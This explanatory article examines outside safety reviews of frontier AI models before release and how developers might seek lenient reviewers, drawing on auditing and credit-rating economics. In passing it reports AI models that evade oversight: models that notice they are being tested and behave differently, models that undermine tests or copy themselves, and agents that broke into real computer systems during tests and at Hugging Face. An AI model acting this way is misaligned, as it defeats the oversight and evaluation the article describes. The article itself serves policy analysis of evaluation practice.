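# Shared Standards for Evaluating AI Models Before Release, and the Incentive to Choose a Lenient Reviewer

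## How AI models are reviewed before release

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities, behaviour and safeguards before the developer releases the model or uses it widely inside the company. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta run most of these tests themselves, but they also bring in outside organisations to review their most capable models, called frontier models. The industry calls these organisations evaluators, assessors, auditors or verifiers, though it does not use the terms very consistently.

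### What the tests look for

To test a model, researchers give it questions or scenarios and study what it does, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone break into a company's network or build a biological weapon. Others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody assigned. Testers also attack the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests from the public. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, researchers at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) check whether a model can finish long tasks alone, exploit security holes, acquire resources or copy itself, speed up AI research, and undermine the tests themselves.

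Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, describes a two-stage process. The developer first assesses whether the model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone developing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If it does, the developer must add protections and then assess whether they work well enough to go ahead. A result just under the threshold therefore spares the developer considerable work and delay, and a reviewer's judgement matters most near the threshold. For example, the Forum says an outsider should rerun the tests when a model narrowly misses the threshold for autonomous AI research.

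A review's results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort and tools used to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. This problem was already present when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), from which METR grew, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its 2023 release. According to a passage quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a reliable judgement of that model's risky capabilities would have required further experiments on the final version, with ARC doing its own fine-tuning (additional training on chosen examples).

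Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize test results much beyond the specific settings in which researchers obtained them. Models have also become better at noticing when they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Conrad Stosz of the nonprofit Transluce still ranks evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about safety, which seems right, if only because there is so little other evidence. Because the science is so imprecise, two competent reviewers can honestly reach different conclusions about the same model, and a developer who prefers the milder conclusion can get it from an honest reviewer.

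### Evaluations, audits and certificates

An evaluation in this sense examines a model, whereas an audit checks whether a company follows its own safety policy, whether its security works, and whether its managers hear about incidents. The Forum distinguishes between the two and excludes both general auditing and legal compliance checks from its account of third-party assessment.

Reviewers have begun to do both. METR lists among its recent work a three-week exercise in March 2026 in which a staff member attacked Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and a similar exercise at OpenAI in October, conducted jointly with Redwood Research. It also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are acceptably safe. One reason for this work is that a model can do harm inside the company before it is released. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study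 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report argues that, for risks from misaligned models, periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising than a one-off assessment at each launch.

A certificate is a statement by a recognised body that a product or company meets a published requirement. No such requirement exists yet for frontier AI. The Forum concedes that there are no technical standards for capability evaluations and that this makes results hard to compare. So when a developer announces that an outside group has evaluated its model, the group has produced findings and the developer has decided what to do about them, but the model has not been certified as meeting a standard.

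### The steps of a review

The developer chooses the reviewer and when the review takes place. The Forum says developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", but the developers decide what those times and depths are. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that reviewers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

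The two sides then agree on how long the reviewer has, which version of the model it will see, what it may publish and who pays. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, has published an account of one such agreement. OpenAI offered it five business days with the model Astra before the public release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work to fit, but received only four. Under AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions that several reviewers have voluntarily adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, thinks reviewers get such terms because the companies have all the bargaining power.

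Reviewers' access varies a great deal. To repeat a developer's own tests, a reviewer needs a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum admits is often difficult to arrange. Reviewing a company's safety argument requires more access. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and replies to more than two dozen questions. All of this access depends on employees feeling free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC (2026) reported that two of them said publicly that they believed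 they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside reviewers. OpenAI disputes this.

What happens during the testing itself depends on what the developer has asked for. The Forum distinguishes three functions:

- **Confirmation:** the reviewer checks the developer's own work, by rerunning tests, examining their design, or following the argument from the results to the conclusion that the model is safe.
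- **Robustness:** the reviewer applies methods of its own choosing, including attempts to get round the safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** the reviewer lends expertise or extra hands for tests that the developer would otherwise struggle to run.

A company could use the term "third-party assessment" both for a biologist who helps write test questions and for an outside team that uses its own methods. The biologist has little occasion to contradict the company, while the team may find that the company's central safety claim is wrong.

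The reviewer then reports to the developer, usually before anyone else sees the findings. This lets the developer fix a fault and test again, which is the main reason testing before release is useful. The Forum recommends repeated rounds of feedback for reviews of safety arguments. METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, made recommendations, and later published them with OpenAI's follow-up. Reporting to the developer first also lets the developer dispute a finding while it is still private.

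Finally, the developer often publishes a passage about the review in the system card, the document it issues with a new model, though the card may say little about how the reviewer reached its result. Some reviewers publish full reports on their own websites. Others need the developer's permission to publish. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, this applies to SecureBio and others who carry out narrow reviews for Anthropic, but not to reviewers with deeper access. Stosz, who also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of reviewers, calls transparency in the field "quite poor overall right now".

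### Who the reviewers are

The best-known reviewers are small nonprofits, of which METR is the most prominent. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022 as a project within ARC, and it became a separate organisation in late 2023. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Its contributions for the whole of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC. Donors may pay the commitments over several years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the growth is large. Staffing has not kept pace with funding. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and Barnes has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers. Apollo Research and Transluce, also small, work in the same field, while SecureBio and Redwood Research cover narrower specialisms.

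METR takes no payment for its reviews. Donors fund it, but the companies give it access to their models and free use of them, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges points to METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suspects that an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the job, but the comparison is a guess, since nobody has written such rules for AI. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has there. This objection is harder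 to answer because it would apply even to a reviewer of perfect character.

A reviewer's independence from the developer can be divided into four parts, which are selection, payment, access and publication. METR does well on payment. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff desks, access much like an employee's, and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This made METR more independent in publication, but Anthropic still chose METR and still controls its access.

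Commercial reviewers have more money and different financial ties. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. LMArena (2026), which ranks models by the preferences of millions of users, raised $150 million in January, about twice METR's six months of funding commitments. It earns its revenue by selling evaluations to companies, including developers whose models it ranks. Neither firm's main business is safety, and investors have so far been more willing to fund measurements of a model's usefulness than of its potential danger.

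Large consultancies have now entered the field. In September Anthropic engaged Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will place staff inside Anthropic to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the work directly. Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR noted that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release. Anthropic has openly acknowledged the payment problem, saying that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

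Governments also do some testing themselves. Britain has its AI Security Institute, and the United States set up a counterpart within NIST, its standards agency. Both are publicly funded and do not rely on developers for business, although they still need developers' cooperation where testing is voluntary.

### What is voluntary and what is required

Almost all review of AI models before release is voluntary. NPR reported at the end of September 2026 that no law required outside evaluation or specified how extensive it should be, and that the European Union's AI Act recommends it for large developers but does not require it. California enacted two laws that month on standards for reviewers and a register of them, and a bill before Congress would provide for licensed reviewers. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 led to a framework under which companies may submit models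 for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). The main commitment to outside review is the White House accord of 29 September, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed. The one-page accord covers internal controls, work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and board oversight. On 3 December the signatories and the administration added deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and an independent board committee should have met to review compliance. The accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump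 AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

Voluntary arrangements with the White House are not entirely voluntary in practice. In June, officials told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6, and the government approved early customers one at a time. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, described this as effectively a licensing regime, with no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. A developer facing such intervention has reason to want a credible outside report, whether or not the law requires one.

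The accord creates demand for reviewers, but CNBC found that it left open how they should be funded, how much they should see and who they should report to. The December deadline gives six very large companies less than a month to hire from a field whose leading nonprofit has fewer than 50 staff. Some will probably turn to big professional firms, which have enough staff but may also do other business with the companies they review.

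Reviewers have described this dependence to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly who worked on both of the state's new laws. "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in," they told her, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. The equivalent for an AI developer is reviewer shopping, which means choosing, replacing or selectively reporting reviewers to get a more favourable finding.

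A reviewer chosen by the company under review can still publish unwelcome findings. In November, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing and two months after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, METR reported that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR published this main finding, although Anthropic's redactions kept it from giving its more detailed estimates. Outsiders cannot see when a more anxious reviewer softens a finding, or when a company chooses another reviewer because its first candidate had a reputation for severity.

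## What counts as seeking a lenient reviewer

Reviewer shopping, in which a developer looks for a more favourable finding, has two older counterparts in finance. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) defines opinion shopping as managers strategically dismissing an auditor to avoid an unfavourable opinion on their accounts. In ratings shopping, a bond seller collects several credit ratings and shows buyers only the best. The reason for the choice matters in both, so a developer that changes reviewers for an unrelated reason is not shopping, even if the new reviewer turns out to be more lenient.

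### The forms of shopping

The simplest way to seek a lenient reviewer is to pick one with a reputation for leniency. The developer does not have to pressure anyone or hide anything, and outsiders see an ordinary appointment. The developer does need to know the reviewers' habits, which it probably does in a field this small.

A developer can also start with a strict reviewer and replace it when it objects. This is riskier for the developer, because the reviewer may talk about it afterwards. A cautious developer would let the contract run out without comment.

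A developer can also seek leniency by commissioning several reviews and publishing only the most favourable. Each report may accurately describe what its writer saw, but readers are misled because they do not know about the others. A developer can get the same effect with a single reviewer by submitting several versions of a model and reporting only the best score.

Finally, a developer can keep a strict reviewer but narrow the scope of the work until the reviewer is unlikely to find anything bad, for example by restricting access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) found that outside audits of the leading models up to that time had mostly relied on "black-box" access, in which the auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Rare failures are hard to find this way. An auditor with "white-box" access can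 examine the model's internal workings and retrain it to bring out capabilities that ordinary questions don't reveal.

Testing at only one stage also narrows a review. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do such deeper reviews itself, but its point about timing seems right. A narrow review counts as shopping when the developer leaves something out because it expects trouble there. Narrowness alone doesn't prove this, since developers have security reasons to limit access, and testing only the final version was common practice until recently.

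### Catering and regulatory capture

Shopping is done by the developer, whereas catering is when a reviewer softens its own findings to win or keep a client. Either can happen without the other, since a reviewer can cater to a client who has never thought of leaving, and a developer can shop among reviewers who would never change their reports. The two often go together because a reviewer that fears losing its fees or access has a reason to soften its findings, but they need different remedies. A rule protecting the reviewer from dismissal makes catering less tempting but does nothing about a developer that picked a mild reviewer in the first place.

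Regulatory capture means that a public authority comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture can happen where shopping is impossible, because a company does not choose the authority and cannot switch to another. For example, a government could end shopping between reviewers by assigning every reviewer, but if the industry had captured that government, all the reviewers it assigned might be lenient.

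### Why honest reviewers do not prevent it

Suppose that a model is unsafe and that each honest reviewer independently has a 20% chance of wrongly passing it. If a developer commissions four reviews, the chance that all four catch the problem is 0.8^4, or about 41%, so the chance that at least one passes the model is about 59%. The developer is nearly three times as likely to get a favourable report as it would be with one review, although no reviewer has lied or lowered its standards. If it commissions the reviews one at a time and stops at the first pass, or after the fourth review, it pays for about three on average.

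A published pass also becomes less informative. Suppose half of all models are unsafe and an honest reviewer passes a safe model with probability 0.8. The table shows what happens if developers publish any pass they get and withhold the failures.

| Reviews commissioned | Chance an unsafe model gets a pass | Chance a safe model gets a pass | Share of published passes that belong to unsafe models |
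|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 96% | 27% |
| 4 | 59% | 99.8% | 37% |
| 10 | 89% | almost 100% | 47% |

With ten reviews, a published pass leaves the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is safe only slightly above the 50% they started with. The concealed reports matter even more in a single case. A reader who saw all four reviews of a model, with one pass and three failures, would put the chance that it was unsafe at about 94%, but a reader who saw only the pass, and assumed it was the only review, would put it at 20%.

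These figures are only right if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, and they won't be entirely. If all four reviewers use the same weak elicitation methods, they will tend to miss the same dangerous capability. If they always made the same mistake, the chance of a pass would stay at 20% however many reviewers the developer hired. Few developers would have time for four full reviews before a launch, but the same calculation applies to smaller choices, such as which of four test set-ups to report.

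Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, modelled when this kind of selection benefits the issuer (the seller of the asset). In their model, each credit rating agency gives an honest but noisy estimate of what an asset is worth. The issuer can look at several ratings before an auction and disclose only the most favourable. Ratings of a simple asset are close together, so the issuer gains little by asking for more. But if the asset is complex enough, the ratings differ widely, and the highest may be far above the asset's true value.

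If four honest estimates scatter around the true value in a bell curve, the highest will on average exceed the truth by about one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. An issuer that shows only the best of four ratings therefore gains about one point on a simple asset with a standard deviation of one point, and about ten points on a complex asset with a standard deviation of ten. If the extra ratings cost the equivalent of five points, only the issuer of the complex asset will pay for them.

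Skreta and Veldkamp tried to explain why ratings had become inflated shortly before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so that conflict of interest could not by itself explain a recent change. Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that assets had become more complex, which gave issuers a new reason to shop for ratings.

Frontier models are surely closer to the complex assets, since competent reviewers can honestly disagree about them. If the theory carries over, developers should gain more from shopping for a reviewer when the review relies on judgements about a model's intentions than when it uses a test with fixed questions and an answer key. Shopping should also become more tempting as models become harder to understand, even if reviewers remain just as honest.

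### Hard cases

The definition depends on the developer's reasons, so it helps to ask whether the developer would have made the same choice if it had expected the reviewer to be harsher but otherwise the same.

A developer might drop a strict reviewer over a security lapse. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into real computer systems during tests run by the security firm Irregular. Irregular attributed all three incidents to the same fault in its test environment and declined to say whether other clients were affected. A developer could reasonably leave a firm with that record, however strict its findings were. To judge whether the lapse was just an excuse, one would want to know whether the developer had forgiven similar lapses by milder reviewers and whether it looked for an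 equally strict replacement.

Anthropic's response went beyond one firm. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, it paused all external cybersecurity testing of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its internal tests. It then introduced new rules for outside testers, including sealed test environments without internet access and continuous monitoring, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Because the pause covered strict and lenient testers alike, as well as the company's own staff, it is hard to explain as a search for leniency.

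Suppose a developer hires the only reviewer with enough expertise in biology, and that reviewer is also lenient. Expertise is a good reason to choose a reviewer, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it as a requirement, together with independence, which rules out reviewers who hold shares in the company. The developer has not sought a lenient reviewer, because it would have hired this one even if they were strict. Readers should still treat a mild finding with caution. If a stricter, equally qualified biologist later becomes available and the developer stays with the first one, it needs to give another reason.

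Choosing a reviewer for speed is harder to classify. A developer may choose a reviewer only because that reviewer can finish in a week and the launch is in eight days. A quick review is likely to find less, so the developer gets a milder result whether it wanted one or not. By the test above, this is not shopping if the developer would have been just as happy with a stricter reviewer who could also finish in a week. Outsiders can't tell that from a single appointment, and the developer may not be sure either.

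### How researchers detect shopping

Economists have avoided this problem by looking for a pattern across many companies. The obvious test for opinion shopping is to compare the last opinion from a company's old auditor with the first from its new one. American researchers did this and found that the new opinions were generally no more favourable, so they concluded that shopping was futile.

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, used British data and a different comparison. A company in trouble may get an unfavourable opinion from any auditor, so Lennox asked whether it would have been more likely to get one from its old auditor than from a new one. He used records of companies that switched auditors and companies that stayed to estimate each company's probability of an unfavourable opinion if it switched and if it stayed. He then checked whether the difference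 between the two probabilities predicted whether the company switched.

For example, suppose a failing company has a 60% chance of an unfavourable opinion from its present auditor and a 45% chance from a new one. It switches and gets an unfavourable opinion anyway. In the simple comparison, the switch looks like a failure because last year's opinion was clean. In Lennox's comparison, the switch helped because it lowered the chance of an unfavourable opinion by 15 percentage points. If companies regularly switch when switching lowers that chance, and stay when it does not, they are probably shopping.

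Lennox found that this difference was a highly significant predictor of auditor changes in Britain. He later applied the method to American companies for 1996 to 1998 and estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals, even though American rules, unlike British ones, required companies to report a change of auditor promptly. The dismissals that looked like shopping came significantly later in the reporting period. Lennox suggests that companies may wait to see what the old auditor is likely to say, want to give the new one less time to find problems, or need longer to find someone compliant.

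Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's auditing, were more likely to disapprove of these dismissals. Independent members were then more likely to leave the committees that disapproved. Lennox could not tell whether managers removed them or they left because they did not want to be involved.

The results vary by country and by whether one looks at audit firms or individual partners. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied the method to a long series of Spanish data and found successful shopping between firms but not between partners. An earlier study had found it among partners in China. Outside auditing, *Executive compensation, compensation consultants, and shopping for opinion* looked at large British companies from 2002 to 2008 and found that executives got bigger salary rises in the year their company switched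 its main pay consultant, but not when it only added consultants. This evidence is weaker, since a company might change its consultant and raise pay for the same reason, such as a new strategy.

Lennox's method cannot prove that any particular company shopped. It also requires a large number of companies that receive the same kind of opinion every year, and the AI industry has a handful of large developers and no standard form of opinion. For now, anyone who wants to detect shopping in AI needs direct records of which reviews a developer commissioned and what happened to them.

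### What is documented in AI

News searches turn up no case of an AI developer replacing a safety reviewer for being too strict. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, since outsiders rarely see these decisions. The dismissals at OpenAI in October concerned employees and their contact with reviewers, not the replacement of a reviewer.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI is not seeking lenient reviewers. In November 2026 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. OpenAI invited METR back after METR had investigated the Hugging Face incident, one of OpenAI's worst failures. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the partners credible but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo's terms let OpenAI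 ask for confidential material to be removed from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

The two sides still set the scope by agreement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a separate assignment for each reviewer. METR, for example, will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), while Transluce will examine the company's own tests of alignment. There is no sign that OpenAI drew these boundaries to avoid bad news, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

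The closest measured case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, LMArena's public leaderboard, and has little to do with safety. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena uses the votes to give each model a score, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. The researchers also collected a sample of contests directly from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models that developers were testing privately. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and 43 including the image leaderboard. Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they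 chose not to release.

To see how much a developer could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both strong candidates in internal tests, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. In a simulation, the best score also rose with the number of versions tested, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

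LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it had helped Cohere test nine such models in 2025. It also notes that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. Its simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and LMArena says even this gain disappears as new users vote on the released model.

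LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation mixed up testing different versions of a model with testing identical copies. A developer that tests ten different versions and releases the best one may have found a better model, which is a good use of a leaderboard, but if all ten are identical, the highest score is only the result of luck.

This is a good distinction, and LMArena is probably right that luck adds less than the larger estimates suggest. But the overlapping margins of error are a poor defence, because a developer that reports only its best score is exploiting random variation. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison also complained that LMArena's initial reply did not address the incentive to submit dozens of models, publish the winner and withhold the rest. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently. For developers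 that had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena instead promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

That remedy would be hard to copy in a safety review. Thousands of people keep voting on a model after it joins the leaderboard, so later votes gradually correct a lucky score. A safety reviewer usually tests a model for a few days and writes one report. If a developer picked that report, or that version of the model, from several, the effect of luck remains in the published finding until someone tests the model again.

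## How competition among reviewers can reward leniency

A developer can gain from shopping among reviewers even if every reviewer reports honestly. But reviewers may also cater to the developer, and they may have more reason to do so when it can go to another reviewer. Economists have mostly studied this problem in credit rating agencies, companies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) that grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The borrower usually pays for the grade, and investors use it for free.

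### The fee and the reputation at stake

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a rating agency that must choose between today's fee and its reputation. In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Good investments always pay out, and bad ones sometimes default. The agency runs a test that is usually right, then offers the issuer a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. Since no issuer wants to publish a bad rating, an agency that honestly reports a bad result earns nothing.

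Some investors in the model take ratings at face value, while others understand the agency's incentives. If a highly rated investment defaults, investors learn whether the agency lied about its test result. If it lied, they ignore its ratings from then on, but they forgive an honest mistake. Bolton and colleagues admit that this is an extreme assumption, because in practice it is hard to prove, even afterwards, that an agency misled anyone.

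An agency with a bad test result will therefore report a good one if

fee > chance of exposure × value of future business.

The chance of exposure is the chance that the investment is bad, given the test result, multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. Suppose the fee is 2, the agency's future business is worth 20, and the chance of exposure is 5%. The agency gains 2 by lying and expects to lose 5% of 20, which is 1, so lying is profitable. Lying stops being profitable when the chance of exposure reaches 10%, because the expected loss is then also 2.

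The agency can charge more for a false pass when more investors take ratings at face value, because those investors will overpay for a bad investment with a good rating. Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies are most likely to inflate ratings during a boom, when investors are less careful and defaults are rarer. If a single agency inflates every rating, careful investors learn nothing from the ratings and trusting ones buy too much, so the market as a whole does worse than it would with no agency.

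A more accurate test can make a rating agency more or less honest, depending on which of two effects is larger. Trusting investors will pay more for a good rating from an accurate agency, so a false good rating is also worth more. But an investment that fails an accurate test is probably bad, so a lie about it is more likely to come out.

### Few clients, rare harm and late harm

In the example above, refusing a pass costs the agency only today's fee, but in practice the client may also leave for good. Suppose the 20 in future business comes equally from five clients. Refusing one of them costs the agency the fee of 2 plus that client's future business of 4, or 6 in all. Honesty then pays only if the chance of exposure is at least 6/20, or 30%.

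| Clients | Lost by refusing a pass | Chance of exposure at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, if the client stays | 2 | 10% |
| 20, and the client leaves | 3 | 15% |
| 5, and the client leaves | 6 | 30% |
| 2, and the client leaves | 12 | 60% |
| 1, and the client leaves | 22 | never |

If an agency refuses its only client, it has no business left to protect. Before 2008, a few investment banks brought the rating agencies most of their work on mortgage debt. In one sample that American regulators examined, 12 banks accounted for 80% of the deals in securities backed by risky mortgages. Bolton and colleagues find that, in their model, an agency is more likely to inflate ratings for large or repeat clients. Reviewers of frontier AI have even fewer potential clients, since only six companies signed the White House accord on outside review.

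Exposure also requires that the harm happens and somebody traces it to the review. Suppose a reviewer finds a dangerous capability in a model and passes it anyway. If there is an 80% chance that the finding is right, a 10% chance that such a model causes visible harm, and a 50% chance that investigators then discover what the reviewer knew, the chance of exposure is 4%. Even if the finding is certain and any harm is certain to reveal the reviewer's conduct, the chance of exposure is only 10%. With a fee of 2 and future business worth 20, a 10% chance is just enough to make honesty pay if the client stays, but far too low if one of five clients leaves.

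The incentive to be honest is weaker still when harm appears late, because the reviewer keeps earning in the meantime and cares less about distant losses. If exposure comes after ten years and the reviewer discounts the future at 10% a year, a loss of 20 then is equivalent to a loss of only about 7.7 today. Honesty is then in the reviewer's interest only if the chance of exposure is at least 26%, even if a refused client stays.

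Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examined the rating agencies' defence that they would never risk their reputations by being lax. In their model, the value of an agency's reputation varies with its record. They found that an agency may build up trust by rating honestly, then exploit it by selling inflated ratings, and that its incentive to tell the truth weakens as complex products make up more of its business.

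The same simple arithmetic roughly shows why an agency's other business matters. An agency that rates only a complex product, with a fee of 2 and future business worth 5, stays honest only if the chance of exposure is at least 40%. If a scandal would also lose it 15 of ordinary business, a 10% chance is enough. By this reasoning, a large consultancy has more to lose from a false AI review than a firm that does nothing else. But the consultancy may also sell other services to the same developer, which would make refusing a pass more expensive.

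### What an additional reviewer changes

A new rival can reduce both an agency's future business and its fee. If future business halves from 20 to 10 and the fee stays at 2, the chance of exposure needed for honesty doubles to 20%. If the fee also halves, the figure stays at 10%. Price competition can therefore offset some of the damage. A new rival probably has a larger effect by giving a refused client somewhere else to go. When only one firm can provide a review that a client needs, the client has to come back after a refusal. Once there is a second firm, the chance of exposure needed to keep the reviewer with five clients honest rises from 10% to 30%.

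Bolton and colleagues find that two rating agencies serve the market less well than one in many cases, because the issuer can shop and publish only the better rating. The harm from shopping can outweigh the value of a second opinion. Their comparison holds the agencies' honesty constant, since competition could make them more or less honest. When there are two agencies, each can charge less for a false pass, because a second good rating adds less to the price of the investment than the first, but each also has less future profit to protect. The theoretical case against competition is therefore weaker than people sometimes suggest, because it leaves open whether a new competitor makes existing reviewers more lenient.

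### The arrival of a third rating agency

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened to Moody's and S&P's ratings when a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival. Fitch had existed since 1913 but was small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989 and mergers then helped it grow. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the first and second halves of 1995–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water, road and pipeline transport.

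Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test whether Moody's and S&P changed their ratings more in industries where Fitch had gained more share. They controlled for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with an average increase of 0.19 of a step in the two older agencies' ratings of companies, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step, for example from A− to A. The effect was smaller, about one company in nine, after they also controlled for each company's finances and fixed characteristics. It was larger among heavily indebted companies, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

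The higher ratings also separated safe borrowers from risky ones less well, which matters more than the rise itself. Ratings became more weakly related to bond yields, the returns that investors demanded for taking the risk. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade (the level many funds require) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies rated investment grade, but where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Both figures come from one version of the analysis.

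Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so something else could have caused both its growth and the higher ratings. Becker and Milbourn found little relation between Fitch's share and an industry's borrowing or profits. Companies' accounts predicted defaults as well as before, so defaults had not become harder to predict in general. The bonds that Fitch rated also tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies, whereas they would be expected to have higher ones if Fitch had simply moved towards highly rated borrowers. These checks rule out the most obvious alternatives, but they do not prove that competition was responsible.

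Ratings shopping is not a good explanation either, because Moody's and S&P rated almost all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid. An issuer could not escape a harsh rating by declining to hire them, so the ratings themselves must have changed. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that competition reduced the future profits agencies could expect from keeping a good reputation.

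AI reviewers also wait a long time to find out whether they were right. Corporate bonds may take ten or twenty years to mature, and a model's most serious risks may appear long after release or not at all. But an AI reviewer generally cannot publish a review before release unless the developer gives it access, so developers have a form of pressure that bond issuers lacked. However, the rating agencies were very profitable and investors' money depended on them, whereas METR takes no fee. The closest equivalent to a fee for METR is being allowed back, and its future income depends on whether donors still find its work credible.

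Regulators also required many investors to consider ratings, which kept demand for ratings up even when they became less accurate. The White House accord could have a similar effect in AI, because even a lenient review might satisfy it.

### Shopping and catering in structured debt

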